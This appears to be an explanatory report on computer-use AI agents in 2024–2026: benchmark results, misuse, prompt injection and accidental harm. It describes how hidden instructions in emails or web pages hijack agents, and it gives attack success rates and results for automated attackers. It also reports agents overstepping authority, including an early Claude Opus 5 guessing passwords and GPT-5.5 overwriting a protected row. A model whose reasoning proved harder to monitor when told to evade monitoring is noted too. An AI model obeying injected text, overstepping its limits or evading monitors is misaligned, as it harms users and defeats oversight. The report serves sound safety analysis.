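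Comparisons within the offline group are safer but still imperfect. According to Steel.dev, OpenAI reports its best result at any level of reasoning effort, while Google reports the best of three runs, so gaps of two or three points between companies are too small to rank their models. GPT-6 Astra's lead over OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol is clearer. Astra was also faster in OpenAI's simulation of response times, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with about 75 for Sol.

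Costs fell too. Simular, which also helped to build the benchmark, ran its own test of its agent Sai and reports 28.25% strict completion and a 73.0% partial score at $15.70 per attempted task. The cost per completed task was about $56, roughly a sixth of the June figure for Opus 4.8.

Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for the two newest leading models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes gains in coding, reasoning and vision. OpenAI promises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Only 34% of the test's public tasks use graphical software as the main tool, so the gain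 could have come largely from other kinds of work.

### Is computer use "solved"?

The case for calling computer use solved starts with short tasks, on which the best agents now score well above the human figure. The failures XLANG Lab found on long tasks were mostly of memory and judgement, which affect AI agents in any setting. On this view, models have learned to operate a screen and now need to be more careful. Strict completion is also a severe standard. An agent that passed each of 27 independent checkpoints 97.5% of the time would complete only about half its tasks. A competent office worker might also get one detail in 27 wrong, but the main results of OSWorld 2.0 include no human score that would show how often this happens.

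Those who reject the word can point out that someone who delegates an expense claim needs the claim to be right. Even with Anthropic's fixes, the best published result leaves more than half the tasks unfinished. A partial score of 77.9% saves the user less than 77.9% of the work, because they still have to find the mistakes, and checking a claim against receipts, emails and bank records can take much of the time needed to prepare it. METR expects benchmarks in general to be easier than the corresponding real tasks, partly because developers can readily train models on work that is cheap to run and grade.

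The word fits short, clearly specified tasks on a screen that stays still. The drifting advertisement shows that agents can fail even at basic control of the screen, and their completion rates are too low for anyone to leave long tasks unchecked.

A separate objection, which also applies to the short OSWorld tasks, is that high scores may reflect programming more than use of the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, programming interfaces and direct changes to files. For Opus 4.7, roughly 37% went to such methods and 37% to the graphical interface.

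An agent can reasonably write code to produce a spreadsheet or report if the file contains everything the user needs. Users don't care how the agent made it, and a person who knew how to write the code would do the same. In the purchasing task, however, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row when it should have added the approved purchases below. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one of the approvals. In a presentation task that called for an animated transition, GPT-5.5 produced a series of images that looked similar, which left the user without a transition to edit.

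The overall scores may reflect the same weakness. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost equal partial scores in June, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks, 18.2% against 13.0%. The choice between code and clicks may explain little of that gap, because the models differ in many other ways and the analysis of their methods used one run of each. The reply also applies only where code can reach the data. Elsewhere, an agent that relies on editing files would have to go back to the screen.

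## Misuse, prompt injection and accidental harm, 2024 to 2026

Computer-use agents can do harm in three ways. In misuse, the user asks for the harm, for example by telling an agent that can file expense claims to forge receipts and claim the money. In prompt injection, a third party hijacks the agent. A user might ask for a summary of the day's email, and an instruction that a stranger hid in one message gets the agent to forward the user's bank statements. In accidental harm, nobody intends any damage, as when an agent tidying up after an expense claim deletes the only copies of the receipts.

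A safeguard against one of these dangers may do nothing against another. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent hijacking by prompt injection, because the user's request was harmless. Asking the user to confirm a payment doesn't stop a user who is committing fraud, because they will approve it.

### Misuse

Fraudsters automated their work long before AI agents existed. Their programs usually used a site's programming interface, which the site could withdraw, or followed a script written for particular pages, which failed when the layout changed. An agent that works through the screen uses the same sign-up form as any customer and can adapt when the form changes. Without writing code for each site, one person could in principle have an agent open accounts under many names, post from them and answer the replies, or fill in loan applications with forged documents. Agents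 are still slow and fairly expensive, so they are probably more useful for frauds in which a single success pays well than for bulk spam.

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it said the feature might worsen spam, misinformation and fraud. It built classifiers to detect when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring.

Early independent evidence came from *OS-Harm*, which Thomas Kuntz and colleagues published in 2025. They wrote 150 tasks for OSWorld's virtual machines, 50 each for misuse, prompt injection and accidental harm, and had an AI model judge the record of each run. The judge agreed fairly well with people about which runs were unsafe (an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agents running on models such as OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out many of the openly harmful requests, obeyed some simple injected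 instructions, and occasionally did something unsafe that nobody had asked for. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

Most of the figures for the models of 2026 come from their developers. Anthropic tests its models on 112 harmful tasks in an isolated environment, where they can use both a graphical interface and typed commands. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 improved mostly on requests to compile information about private individuals or to produce fraudulent documents. Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused 85.71% when Anthropic tested it in September.

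Newer models have therefore not become steadily more likely to refuse. Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, refused the smallest share of malicious requests among the models that Anthropic compared in coding and computer use, though it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. None of these tests included the extra filters that Anthropic applies in its products, so they measure only the effect of the model's training. They don't show whether an agent would have completed the tasks it accepted, or how it would respond to a user who splits a fraud into requests that each look harmless.

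Anthropic separately tests whether its models can run influence campaigns, using versions with less training to refuse. The model spends several simulated weeks running fake accounts on imitation social networks, which ban accounts and limit posting. In one scenario it tries to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions. Opus 5 had median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32, and Mythos 5.1 had 29.5 and 28.5. Anthropic considers the Mythos result inconclusive because the model scored near the top of the scale and its audience was simulated by AI. The model also had ready-made tools for creating accounts and posting. On real networks it would often have to do both through the site's own pages, where screen control would help. The normally trained versions refused both campaigns.

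When OpenAI launched Operator, it had trained the model to refuse many harmful tasks and had blocked the agent from many gambling sites, adult sites, and drug and gun retailers. It also monitored users' activity automatically in real time and used further automated and human reviews to find abuse afterwards. These protections affected honest users too, who couldn't send the agent to a blocked shop even for a lawful purchase and had to accept the monitoring.

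Some websites want to keep agents out, but on 4 August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary order that had stopped the AI company Perplexity's agent from shopping on Amazon. The court found Amazon unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*) because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site (Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It left that ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost (2026), *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*), so the agent may shop on Amazon for now, although neither decision is a final judgment.

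### Why an agent obeys a web page

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, its own earlier actions, and the text and images of the current page as one sequence. Ordinary software can keep commands and data separate. When a well-written program looks up a customer's name in a database, it specifies which part is the command, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the name contains. A model has no such barrier. Developers can label text from web pages and train the model to give it less authority, but the model still has to interpret everything together.

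The agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds, because some are part of the task, such as directions for filling in a form or company guidelines on which receipts to attach. In OSWorld 2.0's reimbursement task, the agent is supposed to act on the email that changes the claim. An attacker's email could look much the same, and the agent would have to infer from context that the user wouldn't want it to obey.

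A hostile page can do more harm by misleading an agent in a user's logged-in browser than by misleading a chatbot that can only write text, where the usual result is a bad answer. The agent may already have access to the user's email, bank and work accounts, and the sites treat its clicks as the user's. Anthropic considers the combination of private data and the power to act especially dangerous, because an attacker can use the agent to steal information or do something the user never authorised. The attacker also doesn't need to choose a particular victim, because the same email, sent to a thousand people, can reach every agent that summarises one of their inboxes.

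Developers can reduce this risk by giving the agent a separate browser or virtual machine with none of the user's logins. An attacker then has little to steal, but the agent can't deal with the user's inbox or orders. As a compromise, Operator handed control to the user when a site asked for login details. This interrupts the user but keeps the password away from the model. It doesn't protect the account afterwards, because the agent continues in the logged-in session.

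### Measured attack rates, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic warned of prompt injection in October 2024. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it reported that the agent's model had recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal test. A second model watched the screen and paused the agent if it detected suspicious content. OpenAI planned to add newly discovered attack patterns to this monitor within hours. The announcement included no attack rate from a larger test.

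In August 2025, Anthropic began a limited trial of a Claude extension for the Chrome browser and published how often prompt injection attacks succeeded in its tests. Across 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, the success rate was 23.6% without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI compared it to online scams, which better defences reduce but don't end.

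The results also depend on how often an attacker can try. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would have an 86% chance of success after ten attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some situations were easy to exploit and others resisted repeated attacks.

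Claude Opus 5 produced the most widely reported result in July 2026. Anthropic placed attacks by professional testers in 129 browser environments, made sure that the agent would see them, and allowed ten attempts in each. These are the results for models using written reasoning:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Environments breached, auto mode |
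|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode combines two filters that an attack has to get past. One inspects incoming content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous. The Decoder notes that the 0% for Opus 5 holds only with auto mode on. The filters account for most of that result, since they also cut the number of breached environments for the older Opus 4.8 from 81 to one. Opus 5's own improvement shows in the results without safeguards. Developers who build other agents on Opus 5 without these filters can't assume that the 0% will apply.

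A separate test by the security company Gray Swan used attacks from public competitions and covered coding and other tools as well as graphical interfaces. An attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, while other companies' models may have had some.

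### What a fixed set of attacks cannot show

The browser test found no breaches in 129 environments. If those environments were a random sample, the true breach rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/129)). Real attackers can also study a new defence and look for something its designers missed, whereas a fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody has already found. In a later version of the test, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models, so the set may well miss weaknesses that only the newer models have.

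Gray Swan's results changed noticeably when it enlarged its test from 1,130 attacks to 1,804 and from 28 scenarios to 37. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% on the larger test. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0% overall, but 4.1% on tasks that used a graphical interface, compared with 0.3% on coding and zero on other tools. Its overall rate therefore understates its vulnerability during computer use.

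Gray Swan also has an automated attacker that learns from its failures, which is closer to what a determined person would do. It made 200 attempts at each of 14 screen-based scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 it succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts. Against Opus 5 it succeeded in 0.18% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting and in 3.57% when reasoning was off. The July figures did not show this difference because a settings mistake had left reasoning on in both sets of runs. With reasoning off, the filter for incoming content lowered the rate only to 3.29%.

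In coding tasks, a stronger version of this attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, without filters and with an older model answering some requests. The rate rose because the attacker had trained for longer on a wider range of attacks, not because the defender had become weaker. Anthropic considers this an extreme test, since the attacker was trained on the same scenarios used for scoring. It reported no equivalent result for screen-based tasks, so these figures do not show how much the low success rates there would rise with a similarly improved attacker.

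Safeguards against misuse can also weaken protection against prompt injection. To prevent misuse, Anthropic redirects some cybersecurity and biology requests from Fable 5.1 to older models. In the September browser test without injection filters, this happened in about 16% of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks, nearly all of them against Opus 4.8. The redirection had exposed honest users to a model that was easier to hijack. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 environments.

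Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported. But Anthropic cautioned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

### Harm by accident

In OpenAI's examples for Operator, accidents range from a typo in an email to buying the wrong item or permanently deleting a document. An agent can also overstep its authority to finish a task. During one evaluation, an early version of Claude Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service and began guessing passwords.

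A test that checks only whether the agent reached its goal, as the original OSWorld mostly did, misses most of this harm. OSWorld 2.0 also checks for some side effects, such as a leaked key or a filled disk, but these checks can find only the kinds of damage their developers anticipated.

OpenAI built a separate test from computer-use tasks chosen because they tend to provoke bad behaviour. It ran the test on its own and Anthropic's models and published the results in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The figures are rates of misaligned outcomes, meaning outcomes that go against what the user wanted, so lower is better.

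| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

OpenAI used the same simple harness for every model and turned off the confirmations that its users would normally see, but the companies' safeguards and computer tools still differed. The improvement from Sol to Astra is large, but OpenAI could have used what it learned from such tests in developing Astra, an advantage that Anthropic didn't have. The comparison between companies is therefore weaker evidence than the one between OpenAI's own models. Because the tasks were chosen to cause trouble, the rates don't show how often accidents happen in ordinary use.

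The most direct protection is to have the user confirm an action before the model takes it. OpenAI trained Operator's model to ask before it submitted an order or sent an email, so that the user could check the work while it was still reversible. The user has to remain available, and someone who receives many requests may start approving them without reading them. Asking before every click would defeat the purpose of handing over a task of 300 steps. Developers therefore limit the questions to consequential actions, but the model has to recognise which actions are consequential, and it may misjudge this in the same cases where it misjudges the task.

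On especially sensitive sites, such as email, Operator required the user to watch it work. This let the user catch mistakes as they happened but saved them little time. Operator also declined some tasks, including banking transactions.

Running the agent on an isolated virtual machine protects the files on the user's own computer. If the agent deletes something, the harness can restore the virtual machine to a saved state. The user has to copy the necessary files in and the results out. Restoring the machine doesn't recall an email or cancel an order, so isolation offers little protection once the agent is acting on other people's systems.

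A separate system can automatically review the agent's proposed actions and refuse them without waiting for a person. In OpenAI's test, this review cut Sol's error rate by about four fifths and Astra's by a quarter, though Astra had far fewer errors to catch. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, and warns that these extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A paused task may wait for the user's approval in ChatGPT, but it stops in software that developers build on the model. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the models to evade monitoring, which could make this kind of review less dependable.
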